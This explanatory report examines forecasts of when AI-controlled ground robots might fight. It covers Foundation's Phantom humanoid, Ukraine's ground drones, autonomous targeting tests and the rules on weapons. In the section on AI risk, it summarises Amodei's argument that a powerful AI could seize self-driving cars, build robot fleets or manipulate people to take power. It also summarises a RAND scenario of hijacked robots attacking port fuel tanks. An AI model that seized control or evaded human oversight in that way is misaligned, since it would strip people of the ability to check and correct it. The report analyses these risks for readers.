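# When could AI-controlled ground robots fight and kill? The near-term forecasts and their credibility

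## What counts as a capable autonomous ground robot

An autonomous ground robot is a machine that moves over land and chooses at least some of its own actions. A recurring claim about military AI is that such robots will be able to fight and kill within about two years, but the claim means different things in different sources. The Custodian's *China's killer robots are coming* (2024) predicted Chinese "killer robots" on the battlefield within two years, a phrase that covers flying drones as well as legged robots. Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027* concerns only robot soldiers with a roughly human shape. Security & Defence PLUS's *‘10 years away’*, which points to an interview with the military expert Ian Langford, gives a much later date in its headline.

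These dates need not conflict, because forecasters may have different machines in mind. A remote-controlled machine gun on tracks is a ground robot that can kill, and so is a machine that could take over a rifleman's whole job, but the two may arrive many years apart. To know which one a forecaster means, readers need to know what kind of body the robot has, who decides when it fires, and how much of a soldier's work it must do.

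### Bodies

The simplest body for a ground robot is a vehicle. An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) moves on land with no person aboard, and an operator or software steers it. Bomb squads, for example, send tracked UGVs up to suspicious bags. Wheels and tracks are cheap, carry heavy loads, and keep the vehicle upright when it stops. Parakilas (2026), in *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?*, argues from Ukraine's experience that wheeled systems still beat humanoids on cost, endurance and survivability.

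A quadruped, or robot dog, walks on four legs and can climb stairs or step over rubble that would stop a small vehicle. One example is the Vision 60, made by the American company Ghost Robotics. *Combat Robots & Autonomous Ground Systems* (2026), an anonymous web catalogue from Artificial Weapons, lists it as "deployed". A deployed robot dog may carry a camera and no gun, so the listing doesn't establish that the Vision 60 is armed.

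A humanoid has two legs, two arms and roughly human proportions. The San Francisco company Foundation openly intends its humanoid, the Phantom MK-1, for war. In CBN's *Could Robot Warriors Save Lives?*, Foundation's co-founder Mike LeBlanc argues that armies build their vehicles, tools and weapons for human bodies, so a humanoid could ride in a Humvee and pick up an M4 rifle. His argument is about what a humanoid could use if it worked well, and doesn't address how well it works. The US Army was still looking into what humanoids might be good for in October 2026, according to *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (Terrill, 2026).

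### Control

Any of these bodies can work under any of three levels of control. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot at a distance through a radio, satellite or cable link. This needs no AI, and the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) uses teleoperated surgical robots as its example of robots without AI. The military equivalent is a soldier in a cellar who watches a screen and fires a machine gun mounted on a tracked vehicle a kilometre away.

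With a human in the loop, the machine may move or aim by itself, but a person must approve each use of force. For example, a vehicle might drive itself to a crossroads and mark a figure on the operator's screen, but it would not fire until the operator pressed a button. Foundation says Phantom will work this way, according to tportal's *Ne umaraju se i ne osjećaju strah*, a Croatian article based on a report in TIME.

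An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human approval. The same tportal article describes drones in Ukraine that find and attack targets on their own when Russian jamming cuts the link to the pilot. LeBlanc, defending armed robots to CBN, points out that landmines also kill without human approval, and kill friend and enemy alike. He is right that weapons have long killed without a human decision, but a mine goes off under whoever steps on it, and the difficulty with autonomous weapons is that they select their targets.

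Removing human approval from a supervised robot is easy. Slashdot's *Are We Headed to a Future With Autonomous Robot Soldiers?* quotes Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on autonomous weapons at the Defense Department, telling CBS that "a few lines of code" would take the human out of the loop. But that change wouldn't make the software better at telling a soldier from a farmer, and international humanitarian law, as Politis notes, requires weapons to distinguish combatants from civilians. An army could therefore turn a supervised robot into an autonomous weapon overnight, but the weapon might be very bad at making that distinction. When armies make the change depends on what commanders will tolerate as well as on what engineers can build.

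### Six milestones

The following milestones keep the different meanings apart.

1. **Soldiers regularly use teleoperated armed ground robots in combat.** The robots have to be ordinary equipment for some units; a trial or a single publicised attack is too little. Ukraine is the place to look.
2. **Ground robots drive themselves across contested terrain while a person decides on fire.** "Contested" means that an enemy is jamming, shooting or laying mines, which rules out a test range.
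3. **Ground robots select and fire on targets without approval for each shot.** The body does not matter. Documented use in a war counts, and a manufacturer's statement that its robot could do this does not.
4. **An armed humanoid fights in combat under human control.** One machine in one engagement would be enough, so this is an easier milestone than the image of a robot soldier suggests.
5. **A robot of any form can do most of an infantry soldier's tasks with no operator.** Shooting is a small part of those tasks. Infantry soldiers also search houses, dig, carry the wounded, guard prisoners and clear jammed rifles.
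6. **Factories build robots with that full range of skills in the hundreds of thousands a year.**

The milestones will not necessarily be reached in numerical order. Someone could give a teleoperated humanoid a gun (milestone 4) before any vehicle can find its own way through a shelled village (milestone 2). A crude sentry gun on wheels could meet milestone 3 and still be worse than an inexperienced conscript at everything except firing. Only mass production of robot infantry clearly has to come after another milestone, because robot infantry must exist before anyone can mass-produce it.

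Much of the confusion about dates comes from adjectives that fit more than one milestone. A robot is "lethal" at milestone 1. It is "autonomous" at milestone 2 if the word refers to driving, but only at milestone 3 if it refers to killing. "Capable" could mean almost anything, but people who hear about capable robot soldiers will probably picture milestone 5.

### How to judge a forecast

Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks. His last ten kitchens form a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to inform the forecast. If he finished three of them on time, the base rate (the share of cases in the class with a given outcome) for on-time completion is 30%, which is a better starting guess than the builder's own confidence. The builder and the customer also need a resolution criterion, an observable event that decides whether the forecast came true, such as hot water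 from the tap on 1 June. "Basically finished" is too vague to settle the question.

The customer still has to choose which class of kitchens to count, and the rate for all kitchens in town may differ from the rate for this builder's kitchens. The choice is harder for forecasts about robots, because a self-driving car, an army programme and a factory humanoid each resemble a robot soldier only in some respects.

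A forecast without a resolution criterion is hard to judge. Bryan McVeigh, then the US Army's project manager for force protection, told Fortune (2018) he had "no doubt there will be robots in every Army formation" within five years. He had grounds for confidence, since the Army had fielded a record 800 robots in the previous 18 months and had just awarded a contract worth $429.1 million. But a formation can be a platoon of a few dozen soldiers or a division of more than ten thousand, and it is unclear whether a bomb-disposal robot in a storeroom counts as being "in" one. Two judges looking at the same robots in 2023 could have disagreed about whether the forecast had come true. The Custodian's two-year deadline passed in mid-2026 with a similar ambiguity, since serving "on the battlefield" could mean a border patrol, an exercise or a war.

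### Why the ground is harder than the air

Flying drones already kill in large numbers, but there are several reasons not to forecast when ground robots will do so by adding a year or two to the drone timeline.

Autonomous navigation is harder on the ground than in the air. A drone a hundred metres up has mostly empty space in front of it, so its software can often just hold a course and a height. A ground robot has to work out, metre by metre, whether tall grass hides a ditch, whether a puddle is two centimetres deep or sixty, and whether a wire is rubbish or a trap. Its cameras are perhaps a metre off the ground, so they cover only a short distance ahead, at a poor angle. A small mistake can leave the robot stuck in mud, and a vehicle that has sunk to its axles usually needs a person or another vehicle to pull it out.

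Radio range is also shorter near the ground. The distance to the radio horizon in kilometres is about 4.1 times the square root of the antenna's height in metres. Over smooth terrain, that is about 4 kilometres for an antenna one metre up and 41 kilometres for one on a drone at 100 metres. (The operator's own antenna adds to both figures.) Hills, walls and wet trees block a ground robot's signal well inside that limit. The operator can put a relay on a drone or use a fibre-optic cable, but either one adds something that can break. Ground robots therefore need autonomy more than drones do, because they lose contact with their operators more easily, but the terrain that blocks the signal also makes the autonomy harder to build.

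Legged robots can fall. A humanoid must balance the whole time it stands or walks, and if it trips, it may break a joint or land on its weapon. If it still works, it has to get up, perhaps on rubble and under fire. Flying machines crash too, but an attack drone that explodes on its target has to complete only one flight, while an infantry robot would have to work all day and again the next day.

The largest gap, at least for milestone 5, is dexterity, the ability to handle varied objects with hands or grippers, including by touch. An attack drone only has to fly into its target or drop what it carries, while a soldier opens doors, changes magazines with cold fingers, ties a tourniquet and moves furniture off a trapdoor. A teleoperated machine gun doesn't need dexterity either, which is why the first milestone is so much easier than the fifth.

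Ground robots do have some advantages over drones. A drone uses energy to stay airborne, while a parked vehicle can lie in wait for days and can carry armour or a heavy gun. These advantages help most with tasks where the robot mainly has to stay in place, haul loads or shoot.

### Robots that nobody has armed

A ground robot can be dangerous without a weapon. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) describe how attackers might hijack civilian robots. Attackers could crash driverless cars to harm a target inside or outside the car. In the paper's worst case, robots and vehicles carry explosives onto the oil and gas storage tanks around the ports of Long Beach and Los Angeles while driverless vehicles block the roads emergency services would use. Vermeer and colleagues worry most about robots that combine high mobility,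 dexterous hands and onboard computing under the control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Mobility lets a robot reach its victim, hands let it use objects it finds nearby, and onboard computing can keep it operating after someone cuts its network connection.

Hands in particular make it harder to distinguish armed robots from unarmed ones. Engineers have to mount a gun on a UGV and connect it to the controls, whereas a sufficiently dexterous humanoid would only have to pick one up. According to tportal, Phantom can already handle pistols, a shotgun and a replica M-16, although handling a replica is much easier than hitting a moving person with a real rifle.

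The RAND scenario also depends on uncertain advances. Vermeer and colleagues say that experts disagree on when AGI will arrive and that the AI models meant to run general-purpose robots still have many problems. They also exclude robots that states build for war. Still, their argument shows a limit of the six milestones, because a hijacked car could kill people in a crowd without meeting any of them.

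### Why the date matters for AI risk

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made the best-known recent argument linking autonomous weapons to the risk from AI as a whole. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) observes that even a dictator needs people to carry out his orders, and that there are limits to what people will do. Fully autonomous weapons would remove this check. He imagines powerful AI controlling millions or billions of armed drones, an army that could defeat any other and also follow every citizen around. His main fear is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could run such an army without anyone else's cooperation. He worries about this in democracies as well as autocracies. He does not call for a ban, because he thinks such weapons also have legitimate uses in defending democracies,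 but he asks for great caution and for oversight that does not rest with the executive alone. The Nation (2026) reports that in late February Anthropic insisted on limits to the military use of its model Claude, and that the uses Amodei objected to included fully autonomous weapons.

Amodei wrote that most weapons then in use in Ukraine were not fully autonomous. His argument is about future weapons and depends on powerful AI, by which he means systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and to run as millions of copies. He thought this could be one to two years away, or considerably further. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun and David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI adviser, have accused Anthropic of stoking fear to shape regulation. In *On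 The Adolescence of Technology*, the commentator Zvi gives powerful AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. But he accepts Amodei's argument about how it would affect power, and expects that states will stop needing large numbers of people willing to carry out their will.

Amodei's passage on weapons is about drones. He discusses ground robots elsewhere in the essay, where he answers the objection that an AI without a body could not take over anything. He replies that such an AI could seize existing robots, such as self-driving cars, or speed up robotics research and build its own fleet. How much this adds to the danger depends on how advanced ground robots are when very capable AI arrives. If they are still few and clumsy, whoever controls the AI, or the AI itself, will still need people to guard a prison or hold a city, because drones do those jobs badly. If the AI arrives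 after milestone 6, when factories produce robot infantry by the hundred thousand, far fewer obstacles remain. Amodei doubts that an AI even needs a physical presence, since it could pay or manipulate people into acting for it. That is a fair reason not to take much comfort from slow progress in robotics, though people who work for pay can still refuse or talk to the police.

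## Foundation's forecast of armed humanoids by 2027

Foundation Future Industries, which makes the Phantom humanoid, has given the most specific near-term date for a robot soldier. Politis reports that its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, told Euronews in July 2026 that he expected to begin testing ways of arming the robots "as early as next year". The online preview of the original Euronews article, *When could humanoid robots go to war?* (2026), presents this as humanoids going to war in 2027, and Politis' headline presents it as deployment that year. Both go well beyond Pathak's statement, which was only about testing. A company could test an armed robot in 2027 and still be years from sending it into a firefight, which is what milestone 4 requires.

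In the podcast interview *Terminator?*, recorded at Thanksgiving 2025, Koetsier asked Pathak how Foundation could already have a production robot when the company was only about 18 months old. Pathak credited its acquisitions of an AI laboratory in Munich and a maker of actuators, the motors and gearboxes that move a robot's joints. The robot's upper body worked by January 2025, and by November two Phantoms were working in a car factory.

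Foundation's military business is mostly research. Campbell's TIME profile of the company, *March of the Machines* (2026), which The Independent (Uganda) republished with additions as *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), puts its research contracts with the US Army, Navy and Air Force at a combined $24 million. According to 24 Канал's *США планують масово виробляти гуманоїдних роботів, які підуть попереду солдатів*, a Ukrainian report, these contracts pay for trials, not a fleet of finished machines. The same report cites a price of about $300,000 per robot for government customers, which Pathak gave Reuters, while Politis reports that military buyers pay roughly $100,000. The full $24 million would buy 80 robots at the higher price or 240 at the lower. Eric Trump, the president's son, is an investor in the company and its chief strategic adviser. The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as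 adviser is testing humanoid robots* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren calls the arrangement "corruption".

### The trial in Ukraine

Foundation sent two Phantom MK-1 robots to Ukraine in February 2026, initially to support reconnaissance near the front. Ukrinform's *US start-up plans to send new humanoid military robots to Ukraine*, which draws on a CNBC report, describes a US-government-backed pilot demonstration that focused on logistics in hazardous areas. Foundation calls it the first known deployment of humanoids in a combat theatre. The robots moved supplies between indoor and outdoor spaces and mapped building interiors, according to Politis.

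These are useful jobs. Foundation's co-founder LeBlanc returned from Ukraine arguing that soldiers there are fairly safe in their dugouts but very exposed to drones outside, so a robot that fetched supplies or looked into a low bunker could save lives. But the list of tasks doesn't show how well the robots do them. An army considering Phantoms would want to know how many trips they completed, how often they fell, and how often someone had to go out and retrieve them.

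Politis reports that the trials pushed Foundation to rework its hardware for outdoor use. The next model, Phantom 2, is waterproof and dustproof, which suggests that the MK-1 was not ready for rain and mud. Phantom 2 can also withstand falls of nearly 100 g, up from 12–15 g (one g is the acceleration of ordinary gravity), and carry about 80 kilograms, up from 25–30. Koetsier gives the MK-1's payload as 20 kilograms, but Pathak told him that this figure was deliberately cautious and that the robot could carry more than 40. The figures may differ because some describe what the robot can lift once and others what Foundation will promise it can lift every day.

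Power is another weakness. Pathak told Koetsier that a Phantom in the car factory works three full shifts a day while plugged in. Phantom 2 will carry a three-kilowatt-hour battery, which would last six hours at an average draw of 500 watts, and less with a heavy load or on steep rubble. A robot on a supply run can come back to recharge, but one holding a building overnight needs someone to bring it spare batteries.

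### Demonstration, remote control and autonomy

A video of a humanoid carrying a crate through a doorway does not show whether software is choosing every step, an operator is steering from the next room, or engineers rehearsed the scene until it went well. The tasks Foundation reports from Ukraine could have been done in any of these ways.

According to Electronics360, Foundation plans to keep a human in the loop when Phantom is armed and to leave path tracking and trajectory calculations to AI. Ukrinform calls the Phantoms "autonomous humanoid robots", which may accurately describe how they walk but is not evidence of how they would fight.

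The car factory is weak evidence of autonomy too. The robots there load and unload racks inside a small cell, where the floor, the lighting and the parts hardly change. Pathak says Phantom is close to learning a task from a few human demonstrations. Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report from the late summer of 2026, says this is still far from a robot that can work for long periods in unfamiliar places with little human help. Pathak says such a robot would need an AI model that understands the physics of the world really well. Building that model is a research problem, so he can't schedule it the way he would schedule a factory.

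Journalists who saw the robot in person were not very impressed. *Ultimate Warrior?* (Miller, 2025), Newsweek's report on a private demonstration, concluded that there was "still a ways to go". During TIME's visit in February 2026, a Phantom collapsed more than once. The same visit produced photographs of Phantom with guns, but these are weak evidence that it could fire them. Three months earlier, Pathak had told Koetsier that the robot's fingers could only open and close together. A person firing a rifle holds the grip with three fingers and pulls the trigger with a fourth, so a hand like that can hold a rifle much more easily than fire it. Foundation was developing a new hand, with tendons that run to motors in the forearm, and Pathak called it the last piece of hardware left to perfect.

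Milestone 4 requires a single remote-controlled engagement, which is conceivable in 2027 or 2028. A human operator would reduce the need for AI, and Foundation already has access to the war and a reason to want the publicity.

### The promises so far

Foundation's record on output is easier to check than its record on combat, because robots can be counted. In November 2025, Koetsier asked Pathak about the company's plan to build 100 robots that year, 10,000 in 2026 and 40,000 in 2027. Pathak first said there was a "non-zero chance" of this, and moments later that the company had a "decent shot" at the 10,000. He expected to build a couple of hundred in the first quarter of 2026 and perhaps a thousand in the second, and then reach about 5,000 a quarter. OODA Loop's *AI-powered soldiers* reports that the company also gave the 10,000 figure to the broadcaster NewsNation.

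The target for 2027 soon grew. In December, TechCentral.ie's *US army eyes rollout of robots with human-like capabilities* (2025) reported that Foundation aimed to produce 50,000 Phantoms for the US military by 2027. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robots For War And Work* gives the same number by the end of 2027, but as the total for factories, warehouses and the armed forces. This is more believable, since Foundation also leases robots to manufacturers. In March, TIME reported an aim of 30,000 a year "eventually". Humanoid Guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles*, which relies partly on the BBC, gives at least 40,000 a year by the end of 2027. Some of these figures are totals and others are annual rates, so they can't be compared directly. A factory could reach a rate of 40,000 a year in December 2027 after building only a few thousand robots.

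The statements about combat are less specific. CNBC interviewed Pathak in May 2026, and two outlets drew different forecasts from its report. The Next Web wrote that Foundation wanted its robots on American front lines within 18 months. Komersant Ukrainian's *Humanoid robots in the war against Russia* reported that the company planned to begin advanced testing with the US military over those 18 months. If Pathak meant testing, a successful exercise in Nevada would fulfil the forecast without any deployment to a front line. In NDTV's *From Ajmer To Us*, he says humanoids could become "an active part of military operations" within 12 to 18 months, and a robot that carried boxes on an air base might satisfy that. He told WIRED that lethal capabilities would come "soon" and that the company would probably unveil something within a couple of months.

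The table lists the statements that can be dated.

| Date of statement | Claim | Deadline | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 100 robots in 2025; Pathak himself expected "over 40" (Koetsier) | End of 2025 | Passed. Foundation had deployed only about 10 in all, though it may have built more (Hindustan Times) |
| November 2025 | 10,000 robots in 2026 (Koetsier) | End of 2026 | Out of reach at a capacity of 300–500 a year (Hindustan Times) |
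| November 2025 | 40,000 robots in 2027 (Koetsier) | End of 2027 | Open |
| December 2025 | 50,000 robots (TechCentral.ie) | 2027 | Open |
| March 2026 | Phantom 2 due (The Independent (Uganda)) | April 2026 | Passed. The second-generation robot was still in development (Hindustan Times) |
| March 2026 | 30,000 robots a year (The Independent (Uganda)) | None | Impossible to miss |
| 2026 | At least 40,000 robots a year (Humanoid Guide) | End of 2027 | Open |
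| May 2026 | Production of thousands of robots this year (Komersant Ukrainian) | End of 2026 | Far above existing capacity |
| May 2026 | Front-line use (The Next Web) or advanced US testing (Komersant Ukrainian) | November 2027 | Open |
| July 2026 | First tests of weapons on Phantom (Politis) | 2027 | Open |
| Summer 2026 | A plant for 5,000 robots a year (24 Канал) | October 2026 | Not yet due |

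When the Wall Street Journal asked about the 10,000 robots, Pathak said that a lot of those earlier aims had been "pretty ambitious". At 500 robots a year, his San Francisco plant would need 20 years to build that many. The 2027 deadlines look little better. If the new plant opens in October 2026 and runs at its full 5,000 a year from the first day, it will have made about 6,250 robots by the end of 2027. Foundation only plans to start building the 50,000-a-year plant in early 2027, so it would have to construct it, equip it and run it at full capacity within that year. Pathak has also said that most assembly will stay manual for now, because automating too early locks in mistakes. That is probably sensible, but a hundredfold rise in output would then require many trained workers.

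None of this shows that Pathak is insincere. He told Koetsier that he needed about five very large deals and that 10,000 leased robots would bring in about a billion dollars a year. A founder who needs deals that large has to talk about the company he hopes to have, because customers won't place huge orders with a firm that plans to stay small. His numbers are therefore much more useful as a guide to his goals than as estimates of what will happen.

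### Would a humanoid be more precise?

Pathak argues for arming humanoids on the grounds of precision. He told Euronews that a bomb is cheaper if an army only wants to destroy a building. A humanoid, he argues, could walk in and find its target without harming the neighbours or damaging the walls. LeBlanc adds that the robot doesn't feel fear or get tired, and that no soldier has to go through the door first. Foundation is preparing to train Phantoms on a Marine Corps course to place explosives on doors. This job is obviously dangerous for a person and doesn't require the robot to judge who is an enemy.

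To clear a room with the precision Pathak advertises, the robot would need abilities it does not yet have. He told the Wall Street Journal that humanoids could replace the bomb once their perception, reasoning and adaptive behaviour "get precise enough". TIME's profile gives the example of a child who runs towards the robot with open scissors. A human soldier would see at once that the threat was small, but a robot might not, and an operator watching through its cameras might have only a second to decide. Prahlad Vadakkepat, a roboticist at the National University of Singapore, raises the more basic problem of falling. A person who trips beside a baby, he says, knows how to land without hurting it. The robot weighs 80 kilograms and any of the roughly 20 motors in its joints can fail, so it is also a hazard to the soldiers beside it.

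If the robots do work, they could change how often countries go to war. Jennifer Kavanagh, of the Washington think tank Defense Priorities, argues that the prospect of casualties sometimes keeps countries out of war, so an army that risks only machines may fight more often. LeBlanc thinks large robot armies would instead deter each other, much as nuclear weapons do. His comparison seems weak, because nuclear deterrence depends on the certainty of enormous human losses, and he recommends robots as a way to avoid such losses. Neither argument affects the date much, because governments that expect robots to save their own soldiers' lives are unlikely to wait until the disagreement is settled.

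### Other short dates

Colby Adcock, chief executive of the military AI company Scout AI, told TIME that humanoid soldiers were "probably a couple years out" from being deployed in combat. This is closer than anything Pathak has said to the claim that robot soldiers are two years away. Adcock sits on the board of the humanoid maker Figure AI, which his brother founded, so he knows the technology but also has an interest in it. He did not specify how many robots there would be or whether a person would control them, so his forecast would be correct even if only one remote-controlled robot were deployed.

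His own company's work is further along, and it uses vehicles instead of legged robots. In a test in February 2026, Scout AI told its software where an enemy vehicle had last been seen. Seven AI agents then sent out ground and air vehicles, which found the target and neutralised it with no further human input. The test broadly matches what milestone 3 requires, except that it took place at a company event and not in a war. It suggests that wheeled machines will select their own targets in combat well before humanoids do.

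Two other forecasts concern civilian work. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke of bipedal robots helping tradespeople within two years. The chief executive of Neura, a German robot maker, has forecast that robots will take on all physical tasks in two to five years. Clark could be right even if milestone 5 is far off, because a tradesperson working beside a robot can correct it. Neura's forecast is much stronger. Read literally, "all physical tasks" includes digging trenches and carrying the wounded, so robots that could do them all would have most of the physical skills milestone 5 requires, though they would still have to use those skills under fire.

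### Rules that bear on the date

American policy would not prevent a weapons trial in 2027. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (January 2023) requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, although TIME's profile describes Pentagon rules as allowing automated systems to engage only with a human's approval. Senior officials must approve most weapons that would select and attack targets by themselves, both before formal development and before fielding, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Phantom, as Foundation describes it, would not need the review because it would engage only targets an operator has chosen.

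The United Nations talks also concern weapons that work without human control. Secretary-General António Guterres and the International Committee of the Red Cross have called for a binding treaty against such weapons by the end of 2026. More than 120 countries support the idea, according to TIME, while the United States, Russia and Israel have been slow to act. The two-tier proposal under discussion in Geneva would ban systems that are inherently unpredictable or that target people by biometric data such as their faces. It would limit where and for how long other autonomous weapons could operate, and require a switch that lets a person stop them. The proposal does not distinguish humanoids from armed drones, and Pathak sees no reason to treat them differently.

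The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members work by consensus, so one government can block a text. Their timetable led to a review conference in November 2026. A new protocol under the convention takes effect only six months after twenty states have agreed to be bound by it, and it binds only the states that have joined. A ban adopted at the conference therefore could not have taken effect before the middle of 2027, and a ban on weapons without human control would still allow Foundation's Phantom if an operator controlled it.

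Trade rules may delay Foundation more than weapons law does. In July 2026 the United States banned most imports of new humanoid models. A robot now counts as foreign-made unless American parts make up more than 65% of its total cost, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. Foundation buys some parts from China and is changing its supply chain to comply while also trying to multiply its output. Pathak doubts that the ban will achieve the government's aims, and says that without more investment in domestic suppliers the country will repeat the trouble it had with electric vehicles and drones.

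## Ukraine's ground robots

Ukraine, where Foundation tried out its two Phantoms, already uses thousands of ground robots. Nearly all run on wheels or tracks. Most carry food, water and ammunition to soldiers near the front or bring the wounded back, and a smaller number carry machine guns, grenade launchers or explosives. The war is better evidence of what ground robots can do under fire than any company's plans. But most reports come from the Ukrainian government, army units and manufacturers, who all have reasons to make the robots look good.

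### Why they spread

In the first years of the full-scale invasion, Ukrainian units supplied the front with pickup trucks and armoured vehicles. Small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera and usually crashes into the target, made this extremely dangerous. *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026), an article for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, dates the change to late 2023, when Ukrainian forces began experimenting with land drones for supply and evacuation. Russia later added drones steered through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot stop, and these extended the danger deep into the Ukrainian rear. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine to build 25,000 combat robots*, Ukraine was losing trucks and armour faster than it could replace them. Walking is not much safer. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a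 Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) describes a battlefield where the enemy can see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres of the front line.

Drones hit UGVs too, but nobody is aboard. A UGV is also smaller than a truck, harder to spot and much cheaper. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine is first country to fund combat humanoid robots* reports that Ukrainian forces had received 1,028 ground robots worth $11.7 million through one official marketplace by mid-2026. That is about $11,400 each, so one Phantom, at its reported price, costs as much as 9 to 26 of them.

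Units need ground robots to be cheap. UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* quotes a platoon commander who says the cost is significant when his unit loses three or four vehicles in a week. He also admits wounded soldiers don't always agree to ride on one, which is understandable because the vehicles move slowly and mostly over open ground.

### Thirty thousand missions a month

The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence counted 7,511 ground-robot missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October (about a thousand a day), according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Monthly missions grew 4.18-fold in those nine months, doubling about every 4.4 months on average.

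The number of monthly missions grew unevenly. *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026) gives 9,072 missions for March, 14,059 for May and 19,969 for July, and UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) gives 25,143 for August. Between March and August, the number doubled every 3.4 months. From August to October, growth slowed to a rate at which doubling would take more than six months, though two months are too few to show that the boom is ending.

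These are logistics and evacuation missions, so the figures show how quickly robots are taking over supply but provide little evidence about fighting. UA.News reports that ground robots carry out at most 0.3% of all medical evacuations.

The army also rewards units for the missions they report. Units log them in DELTA, the armed forces' digital system for planning and tracking operations. The system calculates "e-points" for each mission once someone has verified the result, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *DELTA expands mission reporting and result tracking for ground robotic systems*. Units spend these points on equipment in an online market run by Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster. By late August 2026 they had used them to order ground robots worth almost 1.9 billion hryvnias, or roughly $45 million. This probably helps good units get more robots, but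 it also gives every unit a reason to log trips it might once have left unreported.

Much of the growth came from more units reporting. Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions* reports that the number of reporting units rose from 117 to 230 in about the first five months of the year. Missions rose from 7,511 in January to 14,059 in May, so the average per reporting unit fell slightly, from 64 to 61. Some of the newly reporting units had probably just received their first robots, while others may have started to log missions they were already carrying out.

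These numbers leave out most failed trips because DELTA logs successful missions. In the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*, a Ukrainian officer says that in some conditions, Russian drones and rough terrain stop the robots from reaching their destination four times out of five. If that failure rate is common on the worst stretches of the front, a unit there needs five attempts on average for each mission counted.

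Ukraine's UGV purchases have grown quickly but are behind schedule. In April, then defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov planned to contract 25,000 UGVs in the first half of 2026, according to Military Times' *Ukraine to field 25,000 ground robots in push to replace soldiers* (2026). By late August, the ministry reported contracts for more than 22,000, almost twice the total for all of 2025. President Volodymyr Zelensky had set a higher target of at least 50,000 UGVs in the field during 2026, according to Milwaukee Independent's *Ukraine races to field ground robots*. Purchases by individual brigades count towards that target, but robots contracted in August may not reach the front until 2027.

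Russia also uses ground robots on a large scale. LB.ua's *Сили оборони уразили понад 4000 ворожих НРК від початку року* (2026) reports the ministry's claim that Ukrainian drones destroyed or disabled 4,073 Russian ground robots between January and 23 November 2026. The ministry says it has video of every hit. However, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) points out that the General Staff had counted only 3,213 since 2022. The ministry's total includes robots that were only disabled, which may explain part of the gap. Even by the lower count, Russia has sent thousands of ground robots towards the front.

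### Armed robots in combat

Armed ground robots predate this war's supply robots. Russia had already tried its heavy Uran-9 in Syria. The Ukrainian machines are mostly lighter and cheaper, and crews treat them as expendable. Some drive up to a dugout, fire a machine gun from a turret and withdraw. Others carry explosives to a target and detonate there. In January 2026 the 3rd Assault Brigade released footage of a UGV carrying 12 anti-tank mines in an attack on Russian soldiers sheltering in a building.

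The best-known assault took place in Kharkiv Oblast in the summer of 2025. NC13, a robotic strike unit of the same brigade, attacked a fortified Russian position with flying drones and ground robots and no infantry. According to Military Times, the Russian soldiers held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender, and drones then guided them into captivity.

In April 2026 Zelensky announced that Ukraine had, for the first time in the war, taken an enemy position using only unmanned platforms. Some outlets reported this as a new event, and Euromaidan Press dates the capture to April, but Military Times links the announcement to NC13's 2025 assault. Zelensky did not name the operation, and 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* points to another possible operation, an attack north of Kharkiv by the Khartiia brigade with 50 flying drones and a number of ground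 robots. Soldiers who later entered that position found Russian corpses, and no surrender was reported. Zelensky did mention a surrender, so NC13's assault fits better, and it would be a mistake to count his announcement as a second robotic victory.

The summer 2025 assault shows that robots can take a position, but not that they can hold one. Kirichenko describes a UGV with a machine gun that reportedly held a front-line position for 45 days, with maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) identifies it as a Droid TW 12.7, named after the calibre of its gun in millimetres, and reports that it defended an intersection against repeated Russian assaults. Drones watched the area continuously and passed targets to the robot's remote operator when they spotted movement.

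Without the robot, infantry would have had to spend six weeks at that intersection, so it may well have saved lives. But it needed servicing about 22 times. Each time, either someone went out to the robot or it drove back to its crew, and Russian drones could attack on either trip. The robot also depended on other machines to detect the enemy and on a person to decide when to fire.

By September 2026 the 3rd Army Corps was using armed robots in a larger offensive near Lyman, which it called Operation Vivaldi. According to the corps' account in Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026), operators fired pairs of robot-mounted grenade launchers at Russian positions, then drove the robots into the fortifications and blew them up. In another episode, heavy drones flew ground robots to the Russian rear. The corps says Ukraine regained 277 square kilometres in the whole operation, but the robots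 were only one part of a campaign that also used electronic warfare against Russian drones.

The largest reported robot attack took place in the same area about two weeks after the operation officially ended. Russian channels claimed that 28 Ukrainian robots advanced on Russian positions, apparently on 28 October 2026. Eighteen reportedly carried two disposable grenade launchers each, two had automatic grenade launchers, and eight were packed with explosives. According to this account, Russian reconnaissance saw them coming and drones stopped the attack.

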